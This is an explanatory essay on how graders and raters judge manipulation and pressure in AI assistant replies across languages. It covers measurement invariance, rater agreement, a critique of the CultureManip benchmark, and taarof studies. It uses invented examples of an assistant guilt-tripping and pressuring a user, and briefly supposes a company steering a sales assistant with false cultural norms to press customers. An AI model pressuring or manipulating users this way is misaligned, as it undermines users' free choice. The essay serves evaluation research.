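Developers therefore look for markers, which graders can find in a text. Akbulut and colleagues asked independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics which markers in an earlier taxonomy mattered most for people's ability to deliberate, then chose eight. In the invented examples below, an assistant tries to talk someone out of opening a tea shop.

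| Marker | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeals to guilt | "After all your parents gave up, you'd do this to them?" |
| Appeals to fear | "You could lose your home over this." |
| Othering and maligning | "People who open tea shops are idlers, not like you and me." |
| Inducing doubt in one's environment | "Your friends aren't telling you what they really think." |
| Inducing doubt in one's perception | "You always misremember how bad your last project was." |
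| False promises | "Stay in your job and you'll certainly get promoted." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone else your age is settling down." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "Decide tonight, or your employer will find out." |

The list doesn't match any of the three definitions. Mike's remark is an appeal to guilt whether or not he is sincere. The car seller's deadline is real, so a grader who reads the last marker literally won't flag it, even if the seller meant to distract the customer. Of the four features of the tea-shop reply in the first section, only the reminder about the parents is clearly on the list. Insistence, flattery and disrespect would need their own markers.

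Noggle argues that no list of inherently manipulative influences could define manipulation, although a longer list would catch more cases. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail may be playing on a listener's emotions or trying to get the listener to give the children's suffering the weight it deserves, and the words can be the same in both cases. Guilt is a similar case, according to the encyclopedia, because it may be fair to make someone feel guilty if they are planning something seriously wrong.

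A marker is still evidence of manipulation, but its strength depends on how often people use the same wording innocently. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages in each of two communities are manipulative, and that 30 of those 100 contain an appeal to guilt. Such appeals also occur in 27 of the other 900 messages in community A and in 180 of them in community B. Of the messages that appeal to guilt, 30 of 57 are manipulative in A (about 53 percent), but only 30 of 210 in B (about 14 percent). In this hypothetical example, the marker has much less value as evidence in B, even though both communities define manipulation the same way and manipulators use the marker equally often.

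### Three steps in a manipulation judgment

Someone who calls a message manipulative has usually noticed what the words do, compared this with what is normal in that situation, and condemned the message. These steps needn't happen in that order, because people may dislike a message at once and find their reasons later. They are worth separating because culture can affect each one.

Listeners rely on implicature and on the conventions for speech acts to work out what a speaker is doing with their words. One daughter may hear "we'll be sick with fear" as an accusation, and another as her family's usual way of saying "take care". They disagree about what the father meant before either has judged whether he was being manipulative.

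Some theories also include this comparison with what is normal. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition and is instead a cluster of features, one of which is how far an influence departs from what people would expect in the situation. For example, buyers know not to take a "last price" literally in a market where every seller announces one several times, but they would be alarmed if a pharmacist did the same.

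But a normal practice can still mislead people. Sunstein gives the example of a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. If every hotel in town did this, regular visitors would learn to add the fees, but a first-time visitor would still misjudge the price. Local customs matter mainly because they change what readers understand and expect, so they don't protect readers who don't know them. An AI system with users around the world will often be writing to such readers.

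Finally, people can agree about what a message does and how unusual it is but disagree about whether to condemn it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Those terms are different for a father than for a shopkeeper, and the terms for a father may vary between communities. Sunstein holds that manipulation can even be good, for example when someone manipulates their spouse into avoiding a serious health risk.

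A yes-or-no label combines all three steps. If Korean and American raters disagree about a reply, their labels don't show whether they understood it differently, expect different things from an assistant, or hold different moral views. Researchers could find out by asking raters separately what the writer wants the reader to feel or do, whether people in their country would normally say such a thing, and whether it is wrong.

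### What surveys of ordinary people show

The psychologist Magda Osman has studied what people without philosophical training think about manipulation outside their awareness. In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 people of 46 nationalities, living in 27 countries, each described an experience in which they suspected such manipulation. They then rated, among other things, how aware they had been, how much free choice they had kept and how much the experience concerned them. Marketing accounted for 45 percent of the examples, research and the media for 11 percent each, politics for 3 percent and therapy for 2 percent.

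Neither the kind of example nor the participants' country of residence, age, gender, religiosity, politics or education reliably predicted most of the ratings. People generally thought they had kept some free choice even when the manipulation worked. The paper concludes that beliefs about unconscious manipulation are shared almost universally.

This is some evidence for a common concept, but it doesn't show that people in different countries would judge the same message the same way, because each person rated their own example. Someone in one country might describe an advertisement and someone in another a relative's remark, and both might report having kept about half of their free choice. They would agree about what being manipulated is like but could still disagree about whether the advertisement was manipulative. The sample also averages only about 36 people per country, too few to rule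 out moderate differences between particular countries. The question was about influence outside awareness, which excludes open appeals to guilt like Mike's.

An earlier paper, *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, reports three studies in which 222, 377 and 283 people rated a list of real-world settings. Individual differences again played no substantive role, but the way the researchers put the question did. People asked about manipulation in general suspected it most in research and therapy, while those asked about their own experience suspected it most in the media and marketing. Researchers comparing countries would therefore have to put the question the same way everywhere, or they could mistake an effect of the question for one of culture.

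Vignette studies come closer to the task of a grader, because everyone in a group reads the same short story. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, asked Americans to imagine that someone had swayed them against re-electing a mayor. This person either gave reasons or gave none, and was either a close friend who shared the respondent's worldview or an acquaintance whose views were unknown. The 403 respondents rated how manipulative the influence was from 1 to 100. Ratings were about 18 points lower when the person gave reasons, and about 15 points lower when he was the like-minded friend. Both factors also lowered the ratings that 428 other people gave to a phone app that encouraged healthy eating.

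In a follow-up with 382 people, the researchers separated the effect of familiarity from that of a shared outlook. A shared outlook lowered the rating by about 13 points, and familiarity lowered it by only about 5. If this holds for AI systems, users who believe that an assistant's developers have values unlike their own may find the same advice more manipulative than other users do.

The effect of reasons fits all three philosophical accounts fairly well. The effect of a shared outlook is harder to explain if manipulation depends only on the method, but makes sense if people also consider the relationship, as Greenspan suggests. The manipulation ratings may also partly reflect how much respondents disliked the influence, which belongs to the third step. People who found an influence manipulative tended to find it objectionable too (correlations of 0.62 and 0.55), and Niker and colleagues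 treated both ratings as measures of a single thing, "undueness".

All the respondents lived in the United States. Those who leaned towards individualism and those who leaned towards community responded similarly to the like-minded source, which is a little surprising if individualism explains why people resist influence. But differences among Americans are a poor guide to differences between countries, and Niker and colleagues expect attitudes to vary across cultures.

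### The word "manipulation" in other languages

Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation by asking whether it fits "our" intuitions about particular cases. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that these may be the intuitions of philosophers from Western, educated and rich societies. Surveys of more varied groups would help, but Jongepier and Klenk add that lay answers might be a poor guide if manipulation is a technical concept that takes some expertise to apply.

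A survey in several languages also needs a word for manipulation in each. Even in English, the word doesn't always express blame. Scientists manipulate variables, and the psychologist David Buss has used "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influencing people. A dictionary equivalent in another language may cover a different range of actions. The Mandarin verb *caozong*, for example, applies to operating a machine and to rigging a market, but those uses don't settle whether speakers would apply it to a father who makes his daughter feel guilty.

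If a language's closest word to "manipulation" is a harsher accusation than the English one, its speakers may apply it to fewer messages even if they notice the same guilt and pressure in them. Osman's finding that beliefs are widely shared doesn't show whether the words are equally harsh. Researchers could test this by describing the conduct without naming it, asking people how wrong it is, and only then asking whether the local word applies.

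## What it means for a judgment to transfer between languages

Suppose Korean raters call a message manipulative less often than American raters do. Only some of the possible explanations would mean that the English judgment fails to transfer, so a test of transfer has to tell the explanations apart.

### Four reasons why verdicts differ

In the tea-shop reply, the assistant repeats an offer that the user has declined: "I can still draw up that budget for you." Readers of the English and of a translation might label this sentence differently for any of four reasons:

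- The word "manipulative" has no exact equivalent. Both groups hear pressure and dislike it equally, but one language's nearest word implies malice, so its speakers don't use it here.
- The marker signals a different act. One group hears the assistant pressing the user, and the other hears a routine courtesy, although both would object to pressure.
- The norm is different. Both groups hear an attempt to change the user's mind, but only one thinks an assistant should take no for an answer.
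- People use the rating scale differently. The groups agree about the message, but members of one prefer not to give high numbers to anything.

Each of these differences can occur without the others. Differences in the word or the scale affect only how people report their judgment, so the judgment may still transfer. If the marker signals a different act, the translation hasn't reproduced the conduct, though a better translator might. People who understand the same conduct in the same way disagree about it only when their norms differ. Their verdicts may then rightly differ, or one community may be wrong.

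Equal average ratings don't prove that a judgment has transferred. One group may see more pressure in the message but give lower numbers in general, so its average ends up equal to the other group's.

### Measurement invariance

A rating scale has measurement invariance if equal scores mean equal amounts of the thing rated in every group. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) explains that invariance makes the groups' scores comparable, not necessarily equal, so comparing them may reveal a real difference.

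Researchers usually test for it with a simple model of how a person arrives at a rating:

y = t + l × q + error

Here y is the rating someone gives a message on one question, and q is the degree of manipulation they see in it. The loading, l, is how many points the rating rises when q rises by one. The intercept, t, is the average rating when q is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the rating, such as tiredness or marking the wrong answer by accident.

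Researchers cannot observe q directly, so they ask several questions about each message, such as whether the writer hides a purpose, plays on guilt or ignores a refusal, and infer q from how the answers vary together. Each question has its own loading and intercept.

Leitgöb and colleagues describe a series of levels, of which three matter for comparing groups:

| Level | What the groups have in common | What researchers can compare |
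|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions measure q | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings are equal too | How strongly q is related to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts are equal too | Average levels of q |

Researchers test which level holds by fitting the model to the data three times, each time with a stricter requirement. If a version fits much worse than the one before it, its level doesn't hold.

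A difference in intercepts is enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose groups A and B rate the tea-shop reply from 1 to 7, and a developer treats an average of 4 or more as manipulative. Both groups see the same degree of manipulation, q = 3, and both have a loading of 1. But the intercept is 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B:

- Group A: 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 4.5, so the developer counts the reply as manipulative.
- Group B: 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 3.5, so the developer does not.

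Lowering B's cut-off to 3 would solve the problem. But B's average would also be 3.5 if its intercept were 1.5, like A's, and its members saw less manipulation in the reply (q = 2). The lower cut-off would then be a mistake, because the reply would be classed as manipulative even though people in B actually mind it less. The average is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which cut-off is right.

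Asking several questions helps if B's members are reluctant to give high numbers on only some of them. It doesn't help if they answer one point lower on every question, because in the model a lower q would produce the same answers.

Unequal loadings cause a different error. If B's loading were 0.5, an appeal to guilt that raised q by 2 would raise the average rating by two points in A but only one in B. A researcher might conclude that people in B mind the appeal half as much, when they just use a narrower range of the scale.

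Scalar invariance is hard to achieve even in careful surveys. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) analysed three questions from the European Social Survey, including one on whether everyone should be treated equally. The 173,071 respondents were divided into 90 groups, one for each of 15 countries in each of six survey rounds. Zercher and colleagues could compare averages for only 37 of the groups when they required exactly equal loadings and intercepts, and for 73 when they allowed small differences. They mention that respondents often distort their answers by agreeing with whatever the question says or by giving the answer that looks good. Both habits probably vary with culture, and both could affect ratings of manipulation.

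Researchers disagree about whether a failed test is serious. Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that such failures are largely a by-product of scales with fixed ends, and defended this view in *Against the Mainstream*. If nearly everyone in one country answers 7, for example, their answers have little room to vary, and the loadings look different for that reason alone. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the key arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. Either way, a study of manipulation should include plenty of messages that people in both groups place near the middle of the scale, which are also the messages for which a cut-off matters most.

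*Rating the Raters* (2026) points out that the same problem arises when developers give automated graders a scale calibrated on people.

### Agreement by chance

Many studies of manipulation ask annotators, the people who label the texts, for a yes-or-no label instead of a rating, and then report how often two annotators chose the same label. This percentage, the raw agreement, can be misleading because some matches happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, discuss a case in which 95 percent of the items belong to one category. Two annotators who labelled items at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5 percent of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

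Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

k = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

The observed agreement is po, and pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Artstein and Poesio give figures that can also be applied to manipulation. Suppose one annotator calls 30 of 100 messages manipulative and the other calls 40 manipulative. They agree that 20 are manipulative and 50 are not, so observed agreement (po) is 0.70. By chance, they would both say "manipulative" 12 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.4) and "not manipulative" 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.6), so expected agreement (pe) is 0.54. Kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. Although the annotators agreed on 70 percent of the messages, they achieved only about a third of the agreement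 possible beyond chance.

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most messages, if one label is rare. If two annotators each flag two of 100 messages but choose different ones, they agree on 96 percent and have a kappa slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. A comparison between languages needs both, along with how often each annotator used each label, because manipulative messages may be common in one language's sample and rare in another's.

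### A benchmark in four languages

*CultureManip* (2025) is a benchmark for detecting manipulation in English, Spanish, Chinese and Tagalog. Two native speakers of each language labelled 100 film dialogues as manipulative or not. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, labelled them too.

The labelling scheme comes from *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an English dataset that defines manipulation as using language to influence someone's mental state for the manipulator's benefit. This is broader than most of the philosophers' definitions. The scheme's 11 techniques include accusation, intimidation and displays of anger, none of which has to be hidden or bypass anyone's reasoning. One example in *CultureManip* is an outburst that ends with a threat of divorce.

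Even English speakers often disagree over such labels. Wang and colleagues had three annotators label each dialogue and obtained a multi-rater kappa of 0.60. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) write in *SELF-PERCEPT* that manipulative language is hard to identify because it is nuanced and depends on context. So some disagreement between an English speaker and a Tagalog speaker would be normal even if language made no difference.

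*CultureManip* reports only raw agreement. The human annotators agreed on 62 percent of the dialogues in English, 76 percent in Spanish, 50 percent in Chinese and 37 percent in Tagalog. The paper reports agreement "between ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and two human annotators" of 48, 41, 28 and 20 percent, in the same order. The abstract concludes from the 20 percent figure that the model disagrees with people 80 percent of the time in Tagalog.

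That would be true if the model matched an individual annotator on 20 percent of dialogues, but the arithmetic rules this out. When three raters each answer yes or no, at least two must agree on every dialogue, so the agreement rates of the three possible pairs must add up to at least 100 percent. In Tagalog they would add up to only 77 percent (37 + 20 + 20). The 20 percent is almost certainly the share of dialogues on which all three raters agreed.

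Three-way agreement cannot exceed the agreement between the two humans, so much of the fall from 48 to 20 percent comes from the annotators disagreeing with each other. On the three-way reading, the model matched the humans in 20 of the 37 Tagalog dialogues where they agreed, or 54 percent. In the 63 where they disagreed, the model necessarily matched exactly one of them, so on average it matched each annotator in half. Its average agreement with a single annotator was therefore 20 + 63 / 2, or 51.5 percent.

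| Language | Humans agree | All three agree | Model matches humans when they agree | Model matches one human, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62% | 48% | 77% | 67% |
| Spanish | 76% | 41% | 54% | 53% |
| Chinese | 50% | 28% | 56% | 53% |
| Tagalog | 37% | 20% | 54% | 51.5% |

The model therefore disagreed with a Tagalog annotator a little under half the time, not 80 percent of the time. This is still poor, about as good as tossing a coin. But the results no longer show the steady decline from English to Spanish, Chinese and Tagalog that the paper attributes to how much training data each language has. The model did better in English and about equally badly in the other three. Each figure is based on only 37 to 76 dialogues, so the small differences among those three aren't meaningful. Xiong's shorter NeurIPS abstract leaves out the 80 percent claim.

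Even the gap between English and the rest is hard to interpret. The four sets don't seem to have contained the same dialogues. A Spanish annotator described obvious name-calling and belittlement, while an English annotator found some of the manipulation so subtle that either answer was defensible. The paper also doesn't report how many dialogues in each set were manipulative, and a model that labels most dialogues manipulative will score higher on a set where more of them are. Finally, the annotators worked from a list of techniques, while the model received only a short question about whether the dialogue contained mental manipulation.

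Translation was also a problem. One Tagalog annotator complained that the Tagalog "was not translated well". Clumsy subtitles can hide what a speaker implies or make a polite request sound like an order. The paper also reports that limited fluency in some languages led to wrong labels, even though it describes all the annotators as native speakers.

The other Tagalog annotator wondered about being "too selective" and thought the first was flagging lines that weren't really manipulative. A difference in strictness alone could explain the low agreement. Suppose that, out of 100 dialogues, one annotator flagged 10 and the other flagged those 10 and 63 more. They would agree on 37 dialogues, with a kappa of only 0.08, even if they ranked all 100 in the same order from least to most manipulative. This would be a difference in intercepts between two people who speak the same language. With only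 two annotators per language, one person's strictness can be mistaken for a cultural difference.

*CultureManip* suggests instead that indirect communication in Spanish, Chinese and Filipino cultures hides manipulation from the model. The Spanish results don't fit this explanation well. Spanish annotators found most of the manipulation blatant and agreed with each other more than any other pair did, yet the model matched their shared verdicts only 54 percent of the time. The benchmark is some evidence that an old model struggled outside English. It doesn't test whether English and Tagalog speakers would judge the same conduct differently, because nobody asked them about the same conduct.

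### A study that would test transfer

A better study would begin with matched messages. To compare English and Korean, for example, native speakers of each language could write 40 assistant replies, and bilingual translators could put them into the other language, so that neither language supplies all the examples. Where a literal translation would perform a different act from the original, the translators could write both a literal version and one they think performs the same act. If only the literal version is judged differently from the original, the difference comes from the wording.

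Each reply would also need a second version without the marker. In one version of the tea-shop reply, for example, the assistant repeats its offer of a budget, and in the other it accepts the refusal. This solves part of the problem with intercepts, because a group's intercept is the same for both versions and disappears when researchers subtract one rating from the other. If the repeated offer raises the average rating from 3.0 to 4.5 among Americans and from 2.0 to 3.5 among Koreans, it has the same effect in both groups. Comparing these differences across groups still requires equal loadings.

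The raters should include people who speak only English, people who speak only Korean, and bilinguals. Each bilingual would read a given message only once, in a randomly chosen language. Bilinguals keep many of their habits and opinions when they switch languages, so if they judge the English and Korean versions differently, the wording is a likely cause. If they judge the versions alike but the two monolingual groups disagree, a difference in norms or in the use of the scale is a more likely cause. Bilinguals can't replace the other raters, because they have often lived in both communities, and some may apply different norms in each language.

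Each rater would separately describe the act in their own words, report the norm (whether people they know would accept this from an assistant) and rate the blame from 1 to 7. They would see the local word for "manipulative" only at the end. Before the main study, the researchers could ask a few people in each country to explain how they understood the questions, a form of pretesting that Leitgöb and colleagues discuss.

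The pattern of answers would then help to identify the cause of a disagreement:

| What the researchers find | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The groups describe different acts | The marker signals something else |
| They describe the same act, but only one group finds it acceptable | The norm differs |
| They agree on the act and the blame, but not on the label | The word has no exact equivalent |
| One group gives lower numbers to everything, with or without the marker | People use the scale differently, or one group is more lenient in general |

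The last row has two possible explanations. To separate them, the researchers could have everyone use the same seven-point scale to rate something that has nothing to do with morals, such as how full a glass in a photograph is. If the Koreans also choose lower numbers for the glass, at least part of the difference comes from how they use the scale. If they don't, they are probably more lenient towards assistants.

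The study would need hundreds of raters, both to even out individual strictness and because the usual thresholds for judging a test of measurement invariance, which Zercher and colleagues summarise, apply to samples of more than 300. The researchers should also measure how much people within each country disagree, since a gap between Koreans and Americans means little if two Americans differ as much. And they should decide beforehand how large a gap would count as a failure to transfer, such as half a point. Otherwise a small study that finds no significant difference could be mistaken for evidence that there is none.

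Even if both groups gave the same verdict, both could be wrong. Artstein and Poesio make the general point that two observers may agree because they share a prejudice. Raters judging manipulation may also lack the same information. For example, they may not know that a car seller mentioned a genuine deadline to distract a customer from the repair clause. The researchers could therefore tell half the raters why the assistant chose its words, for instance that it used a sentence because earlier users who read it gave in more often. If those raters changed their verdict in both countries, the earlier agreement would have depended on their not knowing something that the text didn't show.

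## Pressure: insistence, commands and appeals to duty

Pressure is influence that makes it socially or emotionally harder to refuse. Someone who wants a friend's company on a walk might say, "I suppose I'll go on my own, then." The friend would now let the speaker down by staying at home, though the walk is no more attractive than before. In the tea-shop reply, the repeated offer, the command and the reminder about the parents could all work this way. Whether they do depends partly on the consequences of refusing in the reader's community.

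### The cost of refusing

Let v be how much a person wants what is on offer, and c what it costs them to say no. They accept if

v + c > 0

Suppose the user regards the budget as a nuisance (v = −2), and saying no to an assistant causes very little discomfort (c = 0.5). The sum is −1.5, so the user declines. If a reminder about their parents makes declining feel ungrateful, c might rise to 3. The sum is then 1, so the user accepts the budget, even though they want it no more than before.

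Emphasis changes v instead. An assistant may write "Read clause nine before you sign, because it lets the landlord double the rent", put it in capitals and repeat it at the end. A user who then reads the clause does so because they now think it matters. Coercion raises c, as pressure does, but it uses force or the threat of force, while pressure relies on guilt, embarrassment or the tedium of refusing again. The boundary between coercion and pressure isn't sharp. A manager who says they would be "disappointed" if nobody worked on Sunday may be expressing a feeling or making a threat, depending on whether that manager also decides promotions.

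Pressure isn't always manipulative. A woman who nags her brother to have a lump examined hides nothing, and he may thank her later. Noggle's test for nagging is whether people give in against their own better judgment, but an onlooker can seldom tell. A simpler approach is to ask first whether a message makes it harder to refuse, and then whether that was wrong.

### The English dislike of pressure

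English speakers complain of being "put under pressure" even when nobody has threatened them. In *English*, Wierzbicka (2006) treats the phrase as a sign of an unusually strong norm against such pressure. In her analysis, to put pressure on people is to say or show for some time that you want them to do something, and that you expect them to do it because you want it. Speakers of what she calls Anglo English, the English of countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia, disapprove of this because they prize personal autonomy.

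Wierzbicka sets out such norms as cultural scripts, which are short statements of attitudes widely shared in a community. One runs roughly like this: people think that when I do something, it is good if I do it because I want to, and not because someone else wants me to. The wording is childlike because she and her colleagues write scripts with about sixty simple meanings, such as "want", "good" and "because", which they believe every language can express. A Korean or a Pole can then read an account of English manners that doesn't depend on English ideas like "autonomy" or "imposition".

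Part of Wierzbicka's evidence is grammatical. Linguists call a request phrased as a question, such as "Could you close the door?", a whimperative. In her analysis, "Close the door" conveys that the speaker wants it done and thinks the hearer will do it. "Could you close the door?" conveys the same wish but adds that the speaker doesn't know whether the hearer will. This makes it easier to refuse, because saying no doesn't contradict the speaker's expectations. The verbs "suggest", "offer" and "invite" similarly imply "if you want to". Wierzbicka finds no parallel in everyday French, German or Italian for the way English speakers use "I would suggest that you...".

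Her evidence from vocabulary is weaker. She writes that the word "pressure" doesn't occur in Shakespeare, but Hamlet speaks of the "form and pressure" of the time. He means an imprint, so the social sense may still be modern. She also writes that other European languages have no corresponding colloquial expressions, but German speakers say *jemanden unter Druck setzen* and French speakers say *faire pression sur quelqu'un*, so the difference is at least smaller than she suggests. Her argument from request forms is stronger, because the questionnaire studies of requests also place English at the indirect end of the range.

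A question can leave the hearer as little freedom to refuse as an order does. An employee who hears "Could you finish this tonight?" from the head of the firm knows the answer has to be yes. "Could you at least think about what your parents gave up?" is also a whimperative (a directive phrased as a question), and it puts more pressure on the hearer than "Send me your monthly expenses." A grader that looks for imperatives would flag the request for expenses and miss the question about the parents.

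In some communities a bare command can be a sign of affection. Wierzbicka quotes Abraham Rihbany, a Syrian-born clergyman who explained Middle Eastern customs to American readers in the early twentieth century. He wrote that "please" and "may I trouble you" seemed proper between strangers but ridiculous between spouses or true friends, because people who love one another have a right to demand favours. An assistant that dropped "please" to follow this custom would imply a closeness that its users may not feel.

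### Whether cultural scripts are stereotypes

An obvious objection to a script for "Anglos" is that it treats hundreds of millions of people as alike, when many of them do pressure others or make them feel guilty. In *Ethnopragmatics*, the 2006 collection that contains Wierzbicka's chapter on Anglo scripts against putting pressure on people, Goddard accepts that societies are varied and that not everyone endorses a given script. He claims only that even those who reject it know it and interpret what others say against that background. Wierzbicka concedes in *Cultural scripts and intercultural communication* (2010) that some people may see the scripts as stereotypes. She answers that the scripts can still help people understand one another, provided that they fit both the facts of vocabulary and the testimony of writers who have lived in two cultures. She also argues in the 2006 collection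 that anyone who denies that English has local norms ends up treating those norms as the human standard.

Goddard's reply answers the complaint that people vary. A salesman who says "no pressure" and then pressures the customer shows that he knows the norm. But the reply also means that observing pushy English speakers could never refute the script, so researchers would have to test it another way, such as by asking people in several countries whether they recognise it. Goddard admits that researchers in this tradition may select their evidence.

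Evidence from Singapore shows why such checks matter. Goddard reports that the linguist Jock Wong found no scripts in Singapore English that endorse Anglo-style autonomy, and found a very different way of telling people what to do. Yet the Singaporean students who answered Kachru's questionnaire seldom made direct requests, though they may have written more formally than they talk. Still, a developer who gave a grader the rule "Singaporeans don't mind commands" would be relying on Wong's analysis and ignoring the questionnaire.

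### Offers that people are supposed to refuse

Insistence is the marker for which English intuitions are least reliable, because in many places a good host has to insist. Rihbany described how a Syrian invited someone to dinner:

1. The host asks the guest to ennoble the house with a visit. The guest would be honoured but cannot come.
2. The host says that this cannot be. The guest says that it must be.
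3. The host swears by their friendship and by the life of God. The guest swears that it is impossible.
4. The host says that the visit would only repay the guest's past kindness. The guest denies having shown any.
5. The host seizes the guest by the arm, refuses to let go and pulls. The guest, happy to have been defeated "with honour", accepts.

The host ignores four refusals, appeals to friendship and religion, and finally uses some physical force. An English-speaking reader who saw only a transcript might well call it coercion. Rihbany thought that the English equivalent, "I should be pleased if you would dine with us one night", would sound to a Syrian like an attempt to avoid entertaining anybody. Wierzbicka concludes more generally that both customs have emotional drawbacks. Insisting can show warmth, and carefully not insisting can look like indifference. But Rihbany was one man writing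 a century ago, so his account is poor evidence of how Syrians behave today.

Chinese invitations can follow a similar course. According to Yueguo Gu, an invitation usually takes three exchanges. First the host invites, and the guest declines and gives a reason. Then the host disputes the reason and invites again, and the guest defends it. Finally the host insists, playing down the trouble involved, and the guest accepts.

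*Taarof*, the Persian system of ritual courtesy, covers compliments, gifts, bills and doorways as well as food. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) describe its simplest form in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*. A guest refuses the host's first two offers of food and accepts the third, which is the "real" one.

The formula above needs another term, a, for the drawback of accepting, because a guest who says yes at once may look greedy or may have mistaken a polite phrase for a real offer. The guest accepts if v + c − a > 0. Suppose a guest would like some tea (v = 2), refusing has no drawback (c = 0) and accepting straight away would be embarrassing (a = 3). The sum is −1, so the guest declines. By the third offer, the host is clearly sincere and the guest has shown enough modesty, so a falls to 0 and the guest accepts. A guest who doesn't want any tea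 (v = −2) will still decline.

A ritual third offer therefore makes it easier for people who want tea to accept it, whereas real pressure makes refusing harder, so some people who don't want tea also say yes. So the number of times someone repeats an offer is a poor measure of pressure unless one also knows whether a sincere refusal would have ended the matter.

Some cases fall between the two. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) describes a house party in Iran where a guest has already declined chocolate a couple of times because they are full. The host says, "I won't take no for an answer. Just try one piece." One non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" The expected Persian response is to accept out of respect, even without intending to eat the chocolate. The host has made it harder to refuse something the guest doesn't want, which counts as pressure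 under the definition used here. But custom also lets the guest take a piece and leave it on the plate. An outsider who doesn't know this feels the full pressure of the demand. Many things that people accept online don't allow this kind of token acceptance. A subscription, for example, charges users even if they never use it.

Counting to three doesn't always work either. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, the offer is a courtesy, and the passenger should insist on paying. If the passenger accepts, the driver loses the fare.

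### Language models and taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues built TAAROFBENCH, a set of 450 role-play scenarios, to test whether language models can follow these customs. Each scenario gives a setting in Iran, two roles and an opening line, such as a boss asking an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The model replies as the other person. Taarof is expected in 70 percent of the scenarios, including this one, where the employee should decline at first. In the rest it would be out of place, such as when a chief executive turns down traditional tea that an employee has brought for everyone. GPT-4 compared each reply with a description of the expected behaviour, and its judgments matched human ones in 94 percent of a sample of 50.

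The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. Heritage speakers have a family connection to the language but less experience of the culture than native speakers.

| Who answered | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
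| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as foreigners. They tended to accept offers at once and had the most trouble with compliments and requests. Their errors did not come from a lack of politeness. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 percent of the replies from one model, Llama 3, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent of its replies fitted the custom where taarof was expected.

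Translating the scenarios into Persian raised accuracy by 11 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek V3, for example, went from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. The models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that English prompts didn't bring out, even though the prompts mentioned Iran. An assistant may therefore respond with different manners to an Iranian who writes in English than to one who writes in Persian. Training Llama 3 on pairs of fitting and unfitting replies also raised its accuracy on a set of test scenarios, from 37.2 to 79.5 percent.

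These figures have limits as evidence about pressure. Each test consists of a single reply, so it can't show whether a model that has learned to insist also stops when it should. The models also played students, guests and passengers, and Iranians who expect a guest to refuse tea twice may not want the same ritual with software. The custom isn't perfectly settled either, since native speakers departed from the expected answer almost one time in five.

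Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still uses the 2025 result as its main illustration of the problem. More recently, Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested seven smaller open models on Persian customs in general, using pairs of scenarios in which one follows a custom and the other breaks it. Most of the models readily approved the correct behaviour but also approved most of the breaches. Some accepted both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. A grader with this tendency would excuse real pressure as taarof whenever the setting looked Persian.

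Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested three open models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the documented norms of English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. But when a prompt stated the opposite of the real norm, for instance that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly, only 16 to 43 percent of the answers fitted the real norm, a smaller share than when the models had no cultural information. A company could presumably exploit this by telling its sales assistant that customers in some country like to be asked five times. Extra training on false norms raised the share of fitting answers to between 85 and 93 percent, so developers can reduce this weakness.

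### Guilt, duty, conformity and authority

Appeals to guilt and to social conformity are among the eight markers Akbulut and colleagues use. Both bring in people outside the conversation, such as parents, neighbours or a superior, which a repeated offer does not.

Such an appeal can affect v, c or both. "Your mother guaranteed the loan, so the bank will come to her if the shop fails" gives the user information about the consequences of the plan, while "After all your mother has done for you" mainly makes it harder to disagree. Appeals to conformity can also have either effect. If most cafés on a street have closed, that is evidence about the street, but "Everyone else your age is settling down" makes the listener feel odd for not doing the same. Where people take duties to parents very seriously, a reminder of those duties is both more relevant to the decision and harder to resist. Even if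 a community is more accepting of such reminders, they don't necessarily exert less pressure there.

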